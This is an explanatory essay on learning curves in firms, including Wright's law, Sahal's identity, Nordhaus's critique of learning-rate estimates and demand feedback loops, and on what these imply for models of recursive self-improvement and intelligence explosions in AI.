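# Learning Curves in Firms and What They Imply for Self-Improving AI

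## What a learning curve measures and what it is asked to prove

A learning curve relates the cost of making one more unit of a product to the number of units the maker has already produced. The best-known early example comes from aircraft factories in the 1930s, where labour per airframe fell as the factories built more airframes. Researchers have since found similar curves in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. The gains usually shrink as production accumulates, so building ten more aircraft lowers the cost per aircraft much more at a factory that has built ten than at one that has built a thousand.

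A firm that gets better at its work by doing it is somewhat like an AI system that improves by learning from its own output. If the similarity holds, almost a century of production data is evidence about how far and how fast such systems will improve.

### Experience, unit cost and the learning exponent

Experience (E) is cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, so a plant that stands idle for a year gains none. Unit cost is the money or hours of labour needed to produce one unit. Learning by doing is improvement that comes from producing rather than from separate research or new equipment. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, describes it as an incidental result of production. He describes the learning curve as the stronger claim that every doubling of experience lowers unit cost by a consistent percentage.

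Wright's law puts that claim into a formula:

cost = a × E^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b, the learning exponent, determines how steeply cost falls. When experience E doubles, the cost becomes a × (2E)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times the old cost. This ratio does not depend on E, so the percentage saving is the same whether experience doubles from 1 unit to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. That saving, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate.

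At a learning rate of 20%, or an exponent of about 0.32, if the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51 and the hundredth about 23. Learning rates vary widely between products. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey of published estimates in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%, or exponents of roughly 0.07 to 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero, because their costs have not fallen much over the long run.

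The exponent and the learning rate are easy to confuse, since both are often decimals of similar size. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023) contains an instructive slip. Its example uses solar panels, whose price fell from about $106 to $0.38 per watt between 1976 and 2019 while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. That works out to dividing the price by 1.31 at each doubling. The article's footnote takes the 0.31 as the exponent and arrives at a learning rate of 19.3%. Dividing by 1.31 is in fact a fall of about 24%, and the matching exponent is 0.39. (The article's headline figure of 20% rests on an average of other studies, so the slip does not affect it.)

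Older writing can also be misread, because many authors quote the share of cost that remains after a doubling, which Way and colleagues call the progress ratio. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the "rate of learning" in aircraft assembly as 80%, meaning that the eighth plane needed 80% as much labour as the fourth. In the terms used here, that is a learning rate of 20%.

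The formula can describe either the cost of each unit or the average cost of all units so far. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* attributes to Wright the version in which the average falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. In the example above, an average of 80 over the first two units would put the second unit at 60, whereas the unit version puts it at 80. Two analysts can therefore report the same learning rate and mean different things by it, especially early in a production run.

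### Workers, firms and industries

Practice makes individual workers faster. An assembler who fits the same part every day for a month needs less time at the end than at the start, and keeps the skill after leaving the job. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) dates the idea of a learning curve for individuals to the beginning of the twentieth century. The idea that organizations might have one came later.

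Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, argue that an organization itself learns, and not only the people in it, when people draw lessons from what happened and build them into its routines. Routines here include the rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs through which the organization operates. Employees who were not there can then follow the routines without knowing the history. On this account, a firm can keep what it has learned through considerable staff turnover.

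Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the graphs behind the law in 1936. He plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane on logarithmic axes, and the result looked like a straight line. Thompson points out that Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve. Later writers interpreted it as one, but they disagreed about who was learning. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, separates two interpretations, both of which fit a falling curve. In one, cumulative output measures how much practice the workers on the line have had. In the other, it measures how much feedback engineers have received from the shop floor about the product and the process, so that the job itself becomes easier for a worker of any given skill.

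Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in 1962, in the paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Growth models of the time assumed that technology improved with the passage of time. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recalls Arrow's complaint that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance". Arrow wanted to identify a cause, and he proposed experience. He also concluded from psychological research that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones, which is in slight tension with a formula that counts units of the same product.

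The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, then applied the curve to whole industries. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, dates the name "experience curve" to 1966 and says that BCG chose it to distinguish the curve from the established learning curve, which covered only direct labour and fell by about 10 to 15% per doubling. BCG compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated output. In one group of products, inflation-adjusted prices fell steadily by about 25% per doubling. In another, prices not adjusted for inflation stayed constant for long periods, and then inflation-adjusted prices fell steeply. By 1968, in a passage that Thompson quotes, Henderson claimed that costs of every kind fell by 20 to 30% per doubling and that the decline "goes on in time without limit".

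An industry curve of this kind reflects much more than practice on an assembly line. The causes Our World in Data lists for solar panels include research spending, better silicon processing, larger factories, cheaper capital and competition that held profits down. Way and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the experience curve as the combined result of every effect that grows with total production. That is reasonable for forecasting prices but less helpful for judging how well organizations teach themselves, because the curve alone cannot separate that effect from the others.

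### Learning and scale

Economies of scale are savings that come from producing at a high rate now. A large plant can divide the work more finely, spread the cost of setting up a machine over more units and keep special-purpose equipment busy. Savings from learning depend instead on how much a producer has made in total. Suppose two factories each make 1,000 engines a month, but one has done so for ten years and the other for one. Their scale is the same, so it can't explain a difference in their costs. But the older factory has made ten times as many engines, so if its costs are lower and nothing else differs, learning is a plausible reason.

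Such clean comparisons are rare. The usual difficulty, Mishina explains, is that cumulative output is the rate of output added up over time, so in a growing plant both rise together while costs fall. Statistical analysis then has great trouble determining which of the two lowered costs. Wright's own explanations do not resolve this. They included more proficient workmen, which suggests learning, and machine set-up time spread over more output, which suggests scale. Mishina finds that they almost exactly match Adam Smith's 1776 account of why a pin factory with a fine division of labour outproduces people working alone. Thompson counts three explanations in Wright's paper and judges only one to be unambiguously organizational learning.

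### Power laws, exponentials and hyperbolas

Wright's law is a power law, meaning that cost depends on experience raised to a fixed power. Cost falls by the same percentage each time experience is multiplied by the same factor. Exponential decline is much quicker, because cost falls by the same percentage each time experience grows by the same amount. The table compares a cost that falls by 20% with every doubling of output to one that falls by 20% with every unit.

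| Unit | Cost, falling 20% per doubling | Cost, falling 20% per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 80 | 80 |
| 4th | 64 | 51 |
| 8th | 51 | 21 |
| 16th | 41 | 3.5 |
| 32nd | 33 | 0.1 |

In the power-law column, the maker needs 32 more units for the next saving of 20%, then 64 more, then 128, so returns to experience diminish. Cost can fall exponentially over the years if output grows exponentially, but it does not fall exponentially with experience, though popular accounts, including the one from Our World in Data, often describe it that way.

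Predictions about AI mostly concern growth over time, and the important contrast is between exponential and hyperbolic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, starts from a common formula in which the growth rate of a system's capability A equals k × A^r, where k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, A grows more slowly than exponentially; with r at one half, it rises roughly with the square of time. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so fast that A in the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

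The paper illustrates it with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many occur within four years of the start.

Physical limits would presumably stop the process before capability became infinite, but the formula could still describe a long stretch of growth before that point. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability may rise by enormous and increasing steps but remain finite on every date.

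### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of how AI might enter such a regime in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's failed forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

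In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improving better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains soon fizzle out or build on each other. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which recursive self-improvement speeds up enough to carry AI far beyond human ability. Someone can accept that the loop exists and still doubt that it leads to an explosion. The outcome depends on how much better each machine would be than its predecessor and how long each would take to design, and Good's passage does not settle either.

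### The argument under test

The record of firms enters here, as evidence about what loops of this general kind have done before. The argument has four steps.

1. Firms use what they learn from production to improve how they produce.
2. This is a form of self-improvement, since the organization's own activity makes the organization better at that activity.
3. In firms, such improvement has followed power laws with diminishing returns to experience, and it has not exploded.
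4. AI systems that learn from their own output may therefore improve in the same diminishing way.

The conclusion includes "may" because the argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how a new case will probably go. Steps 3 and 4 are the most open to doubt.

Step 3 requires that costs fell as cumulative output rose, that experience caused the fall, and that a power law correctly describes its effect. Costs have certainly followed this pattern in a great many products. But scale could also explain it, or the causation could run backwards, with goods selling in greater numbers because they had already become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that people have often taken the relation to be causal and used it to set policy, supporting young industries in the hope of pushing them down their learning curves. Thompson argues that direct evidence for the organizational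 reading has been too thin to support the conclusions that strategists drew from it.

Step 4 requires the pattern in firms to carry over to self-improving AI. A learning curve for a bomber plant measures how cheaply the plant builds bombers. It doesn't measure whether the plant has become better at finding improvements, which is the ability that grows in Good's loop. Firms' learning curves are also plotted against experience, while the intelligence explosion is plotted against time. A curve that flattens against experience can look quite different against time if experience accumulates fast enough.

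## From experience to calendar time

Wright's law gives the cost after a million units but not the year in which a maker will reach a million, so a forecast for a particular year also needs an assumption about output. The two simplest assumptions are that output stays constant and that it grows by a steady percentage each year. Unless a source is cited, the numbers below come from the formula, not from published data.

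### Constant output

Suppose a factory makes q units a year, every year. After t years its experience is q × t, and Wright's law becomes

cost = a × (q × t)^(−b)

Cost therefore falls as t^(−b), a power law in time as well as in experience. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, so experience has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), or about 8.6, for cost to halve. Starting from its level at the end of the first year, cost halves for the first time about 9 years after production began, for the second time after 74 years and for the third after 640.

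If annual output is constant, a year's production doubles experience in the second year but adds only 2% to it in the fifty-first. Cost therefore falls at a rate of roughly b/t, which is about 3% a year after ten years and 0.3% a year after a hundred. A factory twice as large would have 20% lower costs at every date, but its experience would grow by the same percentage each year, so its costs would fall by the same percentage too.

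### Growing output

If output has long grown exponentially at a rate g, experience grows at the same rate. With g at 30% a year, everything produced so far amounts to 1/g, or about 3.3, years of current output, and that ratio stays fixed as both increase. (The growth rates here are continuous, so 30% compounds to about 35% over a full year.) Replacing E in Wright's law with E₀ × e^(g × t), where E₀ is experience at the start, gives

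cost = a × E₀^(−b) × e^(−b × g × t)

Cost now falls exponentially, at the rate b × g. If b is 0.32 and g is 30%, cost falls about 10% a year and halves about every 7 years, as long as output keeps growing.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated these quantities for 51 products and technologies. The table gives four of them, with b × g added.

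| Product | Growth of experience per year (g) | Exponent (b) | b × g | Observed fall in cost or price per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 63% | 0.68 | 43% | 45% |
| Solar panels | 32% | 0.38 | 12% | 12% |
| Ammonia | 10% | 0.74 | 8% | 7% |
| Primary aluminium | 9% | 0.21 | 2% | 2% |

Ammonia has a slightly larger exponent than memory chips, so its makers gained slightly more from each doubling of experience. But memory chips became cheaper about six times as fast, because their makers' experience doubled about six times as often.

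Rockets and solar panels differ in the same way. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, put the learning rate at 21.2% for space launch and 20.2% for solar panels. Between 1975 and 2023, however, the cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell by 85.3% and the price of panels by 99.8%, which works out at about 4% and 12% a year. Panel makers simply went through many more doublings. (The launch figure covers more than learning. Over the past three decades, Terzi and Nicoli find, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets lowered the average cost more than improvement within each family of rockets did.)

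### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the calculation also works in reverse. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time at a rate m, for whatever reason, while experience grows exponentially at a rate g:

cost = c₀ × e^(−m × t)

E = E₀ × e^(g × t)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives

cost = c₀ × (E/E₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. So whenever experience grows exponentially, an exponential in time and a power law in experience describe the same data.

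In practice, experience usually grows roughly exponentially, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found for almost all of the 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They estimated b, m and g separately for each technology, and the values of b clustered tightly around m/g. Lafond and colleagues obtained the same result with a different statistical method.

The identity does not show which of the two laws explains the other. Our World in Data presents Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a special case of Wright's law, with chips improving because manufacturers keep making more of them. But if general scientific progress lowered the cost of everything by a few percent a year, any product with exponentially growing output would show a learning curve, even if producing more of it did nothing to lower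 its cost.

Some of the exponents Lafond and colleagues estimated look suspicious for this reason. The cost of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, fell by 3.9% a year while experience grew by only 2.3% a year, which produces an exponent of 1.68 and a learning rate of 69%. At that pace experience would take 30 years to double, but the data cover only nine years. The correction for production before the data begin is part of the problem, because it raises the exponent most for products whose output grows slowly. Something other than experience may also have been lowering the cost.

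Erratic output is of limited help in telling the two laws apart, because cumulative production grows more smoothly than yearly output. For titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, yearly growth in output had a standard deviation of 52 percentage points, while growth in experience had one of only 20. Lafond and colleagues also cite evidence against the view that experience lowers costs. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies that had hardly entered production, and Magee and colleagues found exponential cost declines in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. Forecasting contests and abrupt changes in demand, such as those in wartime, are better tests of the two laws.

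### When output stops growing

The two laws give different predictions once output levels off. Cost keeps falling as before if it depends on time alone, but the decline slows if it depends on experience. In that case, the cost s years after growth stops is (1 + g × s)^(−b) times what it was at the stop. The table continues the example of a 20% learning rate and 30% growth, with cost set to 100 when growth stops.

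| Years after the stop | Cost if output had kept growing | Cost with constant output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 38 | 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 53 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 48 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 41 |

If output stays constant, the next halving of cost takes about 25 years instead of 7, and the one after that takes about another 220. If output instead shrank by 30% a year, all future production would only double experience, so cost could never fall by more than another 20%.

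An industry that follows Wright's law therefore makes exponential progress only while its output grows exponentially. In the example, output has to rise 8.6-fold for each halving of cost. Total spending on the product, which is output times unit cost, has to rise about 4.3-fold over the same 7 years, or about 20% a year. Customers, raw materials and factory sites will eventually limit that growth, whatever the learning exponent.

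Forecasting costs with Wright's law therefore requires forecasting output too. In their central scenario, Terzi and Nicoli assume that payload to orbit grows by 13.3% a year, and the cost per kilogram falls from $3,868 in 2025 to $300 in 2040. Under their most cautious projection of payload, the cost falls by only 75%, to just under $1,000 in 2040. It is hard to say which projection is more accurate, because yearly payload grew by an average of 4% a year between 2000 and 2019 but has grown by an average of 31% a year since 2020.

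### The equation for self-improvement

So far output has followed a path set from outside. Models of self-improving AI are mostly about what a system's own progress does to its further progress, and they commonly use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A, the system's capability or efficiency, rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output from a given amount of computing on the tasks it already performs. For a factory, the natural choice for A is efficiency measured in units per dollar, or 1/cost, so halving the cost doubles A.

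Integrating the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Growth of A over time |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 8.6 | as t^0.32 |
| 0 | 2 | linear |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | as t² |
| 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | hyperbolic |
| 2 | 0.5 | hyperbolic |

In Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to r = 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, a stricter definition than most writers use.

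In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A eventually grows as t^1000 and stays finite forever if r = 0.999, but becomes infinite at a definite date if r = 1.001. Both paths would look exponential over any ordinary period of observation, so it would be hard to tell from data which side of 1 r is on.

### Wright's law in the same equation

A factory with constant output has a definite value of r. Its efficiency is A = 1/cost = E^b/a, and its experience grows by q units a year. Differentiating with respect to time gives

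dA/dt = (b × q/a) × E^(b−1)

Since E = (a × A)^(1/b), experience can be eliminated:

dA/dt = b × q × a^(−1/b) × A^(1 − 1/b)

Everything in front of the last factor is constant, so r = 1 − 1/b. At a learning rate of 20%, r is about −2.1. Even at 40%, near the top of the usual range, r is about −0.4, and a positive r would require a learning rate above 50%. Because r stays below 1 however large the exponent b is, a maker that follows Wright's law at constant output cannot improve exponentially over time.

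Growing output hides the diminishing returns. When q rises exponentially, so does A, and an analyst who looked only at efficiency over time would conclude that r was 1. In fact r is still −2.1, but the factor in front is no longer constant, and its growth offsets the diminishing returns. Exponential growth in efficiency is therefore poor evidence that a process sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly calls acceleration in AI self-sustaining only if progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

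The value of r also depends on the scale chosen for A. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same history therefore gives r = 0 if A is measured in Elo points and r = 1 if it is measured in odds. However, if A reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too.

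Economists have a close relative of the factory equation for research. In the version that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes from Charles Jones,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, and β, which is positive, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. With a constant number of researchers r is 1 − β, so exponential growth is impossible. If λ is 1, this is the factory equation with researchers in place of yearly output and β in place of 1/b. Jones's explanation of exponential technological growth is also the one that works for solar panels, namely that the input, in his case population, grew exponentially.

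AI could change the equation by supplying the researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people, and C is the computing power they run on, the research workforce is C × A. Substituting this for L raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. With computing power held fixed, growth is then hyperbolic if λ exceeds β. The equation for an ordinary factory has no such term, although cheaper goods may sell more and so add to experience. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that a benchmark model of AI research implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. This is a serious objection to any model in which efficiency counts only as extra headcount.

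In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI software improves faster than research effort grows, and judge that it probably does. Dividing the first rate by the second is the same calculation as Sahal's m/g, so the result corresponds to b, not r. In Jones's notation it is λ/β. The ratio and r reach 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. If λ is 1, a ratio of 0.5 means that r is 0, and a ratio of 2 means that r is 1.5. Most published exponents for industrial products are below 1, at 0.07 to 0.7, but they measure the cost of goods per unit made, not the efficiency of software per unit of research.

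## When lower costs raise demand and demand adds experience

When a good gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it. Each sale adds to the makers' experience, which lowers the cost again. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, use this loop to explain why solar panels spread so fast. Subsidies made panels affordable while they were still expensive to produce, demand grew, and mass production lowered the cost enough to attract more buyers. The opposite happened with nuclear power in France. Costs rose as the country built more plants, partly because safety requirements became stricter, and the higher costs made further plants harder to sell.

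Kleidon and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying the slope of demand with respect to cost by the slope of cost with respect to production. When both slopes are expressed in terms of percentage changes, their product is bε, where b is the learning exponent and ε is the demand elasticity.

### The loop and its threshold

The demand elasticity ε is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, sales are proportional to price^(−ε). Suppose also that price stays at a fixed multiple of cost. Under Wright's law cost is proportional to E^(−b), so sales are proportional to E^(bε). Sales are also the rate at which experience grows, which gives

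dE/dt = K × E^(bε)

where K is a constant that depends on the size of the market and the markup. This has the same form as the equation for self-improvement, with experience in place of capability and bε in place of r. Experience therefore grows exponentially if bε is 1, hyperbolically if it is more, and only as t^(1/(1 − bε)), a power of time, if it is less.

At a learning rate of 20%, the threshold elasticity is 1/b, or about 3.1. Each halving of cost requires 8.6 times as much experience, and at this elasticity halving the price also multiplies sales by 8.6, so each halving takes as long as the one before. At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies sales by only 2.8, so each halving takes about three times as long as the one before.

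That is still a large improvement on constant output. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the loop would cut the factory's times for its first three halvings of cost from 9, 74 and 640 years to about 3, 9 and 28 years.

To express the loop in terms of efficiency, take A = 1/cost = E^b/a as before and differentiate. The rate of change of A is proportional to E^(b − 1 + bε), and since E is proportional to A^(1/b),

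r = 1 + ε − 1/b

When ε is zero, this is the factory with constant output. Each increase of one in ε raises r by one, and r exceeds 1 when ε exceeds 1/b. The table uses a learning rate of 20%.

| Elasticity (ε) | Feedback strength (bε) | Experience over time | Cost over time | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | as t | as t^(−0.32) | −2.1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | as t^1.5 | as t^(−0.47) | −1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | as t^1.9 | as t^(−0.62) | −0.6 |
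| 3.1 | 1 | exponential | exponential fall | 1 |
| 4 | 1.29 | infinite at a finite date | zero at the same date | 1.9 |

Above the threshold, the time left before the formula reaches infinity is E/q divided by (bε − 1), where q is current yearly output. An industry with an elasticity of 4 whose past production amounts to 3.3 years of current output would have about 12 years left. At least one of the formula's assumptions would fail before then, most likely the assumption that elasticity is constant.

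The threshold falls sharply as the learning rate rises. At a learning rate of 5%, the elasticity would have to exceed 13.5, which is hard to imagine for any product. At 40%, it would only have to exceed 1.4.

### Outside progress and outside demand

Costs also fall for reasons other than experience, and demand grows for reasons other than price. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, adds both to the loop. In his model h is the yearly rate at which cost would fall without any learning, thanks to research, economies of scale or inventions from other industries. The yearly rate at which demand would grow at an unchanged price, because population and incomes rise, is z. If cost falls at a steady rate p and output grows at a steady rate g, then

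p = h + b × g

g = ε × p + z

Each equation contains the other's unknown, which is the loop in another form. Solving them gives

p = (h + b × z)/(1 − bε)

g = (ε × h + z)/(1 − bε)

With a learning rate of 20%, an elasticity (ε) of 1.5, outside progress (h) of 3% a year and outside demand growth (z) of 2% a year, cost would fall by h + bz, or 3.6% a year, if sales did not respond to price. When sales respond to price, cost falls by 7.0% a year, about 1.9 times as fast. This multiplier, 1/(1 − bε), arises because each 1% fall in cost raises sales by 1.5%, which lowers cost by a further 0.48%, which raises sales again, in ever smaller steps.

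If h and z are both zero, the formula gives a steady rate of decline of zero. Cost still falls, but only as a power of time, so the percentage fall each year shrinks towards zero. A loop below the threshold amplifies outside drivers but cannot replace them. At a feedback strength of 0.9 the multiplier is 10, so an industry could turn modest outside progress into a large fall in cost.

### Why the learning rate is hard to measure

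By Sahal's identity, the slope that analysts measure to estimate b is p/g. In Nordhaus's model it works out as

slope = (h + b × z)/(ε × h + z)

When h is zero, this equals b. Otherwise it mixes learning with outside progress and the behaviour of customers.

Suppose nobody learns, so that b is zero, while outside progress is 3% a year, the elasticity is 1.5 and outside demand grows by 2% a year. Cost then falls by 3% a year and output grows by 6.5%. The slope is 0.46, so a regression would give a learning rate of about 27%. If makers do learn, at a true rate of 20%, the same regression gives 32%. Nordhaus's example has outside progress of 1%, outside demand growth of 4% and an elasticity of 1. A true exponent of zero then appears as 0.2, and a true exponent of 0.25 appears as 0.4.

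The bias is upward whenever h is positive and bε is below 1. (Nordhaus's text gives the condition as bε above 1, but his equation requires the opposite.)

If demand has no outside source of growth, the estimate is even worse, because the slope is then 1/ε whatever the value of b. Clancy gives a hypothetical example in which solar panels become 20% cheaper every two years for reasons unrelated to experience, and each price cut doubles demand. Experience then doubles every two years, and the data perfectly fit a learning rate of 20%, even though the slope measures how strongly demand responds to price.

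Experience and calendar time usually rise together, so a regression that includes both can fail to separate learning from outside progress. Using productivity data for the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 0.28 with experience alone, a believable learning rate of about 18%. When he added time, the exponent rose to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% per doubling of experience. In a shorter version of the paper of the same title, Nordhaus (2011) reports that the errors of the simpler regression were also strongly correlated from one year to the next, at 0.89. The regression therefore contained much less independent information than sixty years of data would suggest.

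He then estimated exponents for 34 industry groups. Without a time trend, only 4 of the 34 fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible, and the largest was 10.1. When he added a time trend, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (correlation 0.009).

These industry groups are as broad as farming, retail and air transport, and Nordhaus had to guess how much each had produced before its data began. We can learn little about a single factory making a single product from wild estimates based on such broad data. But the estimates are a strong reason not to infer a learning rate from an industry's price history.

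A planner who believes in a learning curve counts each unit made today as an investment that lowers later costs, so the planner considers its true cost lower than its current production cost. Nordhaus calculates that if the planner assumes a learning exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, but costs actually fall for reasons unrelated to cumulative production, the planner will understate the true cost of another unit by 39 to 51%.

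### Has any industry crossed the threshold?

Memory chips are a natural candidate because their prices have fallen so fast. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, estimated both parts of the loop from quarterly data on chip sales and prices. He found a demand elasticity of about 1, close to earlier estimates. For the 256-kilobit chip, he found a learning exponent of 0.34, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 21%. The feedback strength is therefore about 0.34. Lafond and colleagues found a higher exponent of 0.68 for memory chips over several decades, but that would raise the feedback strength to only 0.68.

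Elasticities depend on how long customers have to respond. During a slump, demand can respond very weakly to lower prices. *DRAM Bubbles* (2010), an issue of the trade newsletter The Chip Insider, calls the market "highly price inelastic" and explains that new capacity "hammers prices down" when demand is slow. Over decades, engineers find new uses for cheap chips, so demand probably responds more strongly.

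The growth of the industry fits that view but doesn't prove it. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that US semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.04% of GDP in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997. Chip prices fell steeply over the same period. At an elasticity of exactly 1, falling prices leave total spending unchanged, so the rise must have come from a higher long-run elasticity, growth in demand unrelated to price, or both.

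Subsidies make it difficult to isolate how demand for solar panels responds to price, and the elasticity of 3.1 implied by Clancy's example is assumed rather than measured. Growth and price data do put a ceiling on the elasticity, however. In Nordhaus's model, g = ε × p + z, where g is the market's growth rate, ε is the elasticity, p is the rate at which prices fall, and z is growth from outside forces. Unless outside forces are shrinking the market, ε cannot exceed g/p. Solar experience grew by 32% a year while prices fell by 12%, so the ceiling is about 2.7. For memory chips, experience grew by 63% and prices fell by 45%, so it is 1.4. Both ceilings assume that lower prices caused all the growth, which is certainly untrue for solar panels in the years when Germany was subsidizing them.

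The same reasoning limits the feedback strength of any industry that grows at a steady exponential rate. Its elasticity is at most g/p and its true exponent at most p/g, as long as outside progress is not negative. Their product is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 only if price explains all the growth in demand and experience explains all the fall in cost. In an industry well above the threshold, experience would grow by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Since Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth for almost all of their 62 technologies, industries must rarely, if ever, have stayed above the threshold for long.

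Price declines sometimes accelerate for a few years. Flamm's figures show memory chip prices falling by about 12% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 64% a year from 1995 to 1998. Price declines for Intel's microprocessors also accelerated, from 47% to 62% a year. Flamm attributes part of the acceleration to manufacturers introducing new generations of production technology every two years instead of every three, and much of the remainder to temporary causes such as swings in demand and fiercer competition. He judged that declines above 60% could not last and expected something over 40%. A loop above its threshold could also produce such a pattern, but no elasticity or growth record here establishes that an industry has crossed the threshold, even for those few years.

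### When price does not follow cost

The loop equation assumes that makers pass on each reduction in cost, but a firm that expects to learn may have reason not to. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, describes a model by Michael Spence in which a firm treats early production as a way to lower its later costs. If the firm can vary its output freely and demand conditions do not change, it does best to charge the same price throughout the product's life, based on what the last unit will cost to make. It may sell below cost at first. Because the price already reflects future learning, later cost reductions do not lower it and so bring in no additional sales.

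Actual chip prices fall quickly at first and then level off. Flamm gets a more realistic price path by limiting the modeled firm's factory capacity. The factory runs at full capacity from the start, and learning raises the share of working chips on each slice of silicon. Output therefore rises, and the price has to fall for the market to absorb it. In this version, experience increases supply directly, without a manager first deciding to pass on savings.

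### Saturation, boom and bust

A constant elasticity means that each halving of the price multiplies sales by the same factor, even when almost everyone who wants the product already has it. Real markets fill up. Kleidon and colleagues describe the spread of a technology with the logistic equation,

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the electricity that the technology supplies, K is total electricity consumption and r here is the initial growth rate. While N is small, growth is nearly exponential. Once the technology supplies half of all electricity, its percentage growth rate has halved, and at 90% it is down to a tenth. Solar and wind power, taken together, have followed this curve closely in Germany, the United States, China and India. The ceiling can itself move, since China's electricity generation rose about tenfold between 2000 and 2024, but for a given market saturation weakens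 the loop however steep the learning curve is.

Markets for durable goods saturate abruptly, because a household that has just bought a camcorder does not need another for years. Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (1995), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Learning Curve Strategy*, simulated two firms competing in such a market. A firm's costs fell by 30% each time its experience doubled. At the starting price of $1,000 there were 60 million potential buyers, and owners replaced about 10% of their units each year. An aggressive firm cut prices and built enough capacity for at least 80% of the market, to move down the learning curve ahead of its rival. A conservative firm sought half the market, or less if it expected a glut.

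When firms could adjust capacity instantly, each did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did. But both earned less when both were aggressive than when neither was.

Sterman and colleagues then gave the firms an average delay of one year in adjusting capacity and had them forecast demand by extending recent trends. In a fast-growing market, the aggressive firm soon planned for growth of more than 100% a year. Capacity was short at first, so prices rose above normal even as costs fell. Orders peaked shortly before the sixth year, but factories planned during the boom were still opening. The aggressive firm ended up using less than half of its capacity and lost more than $2 billion a year at the worst point. Its discounted profits over 40 years were −$1.7 billion.

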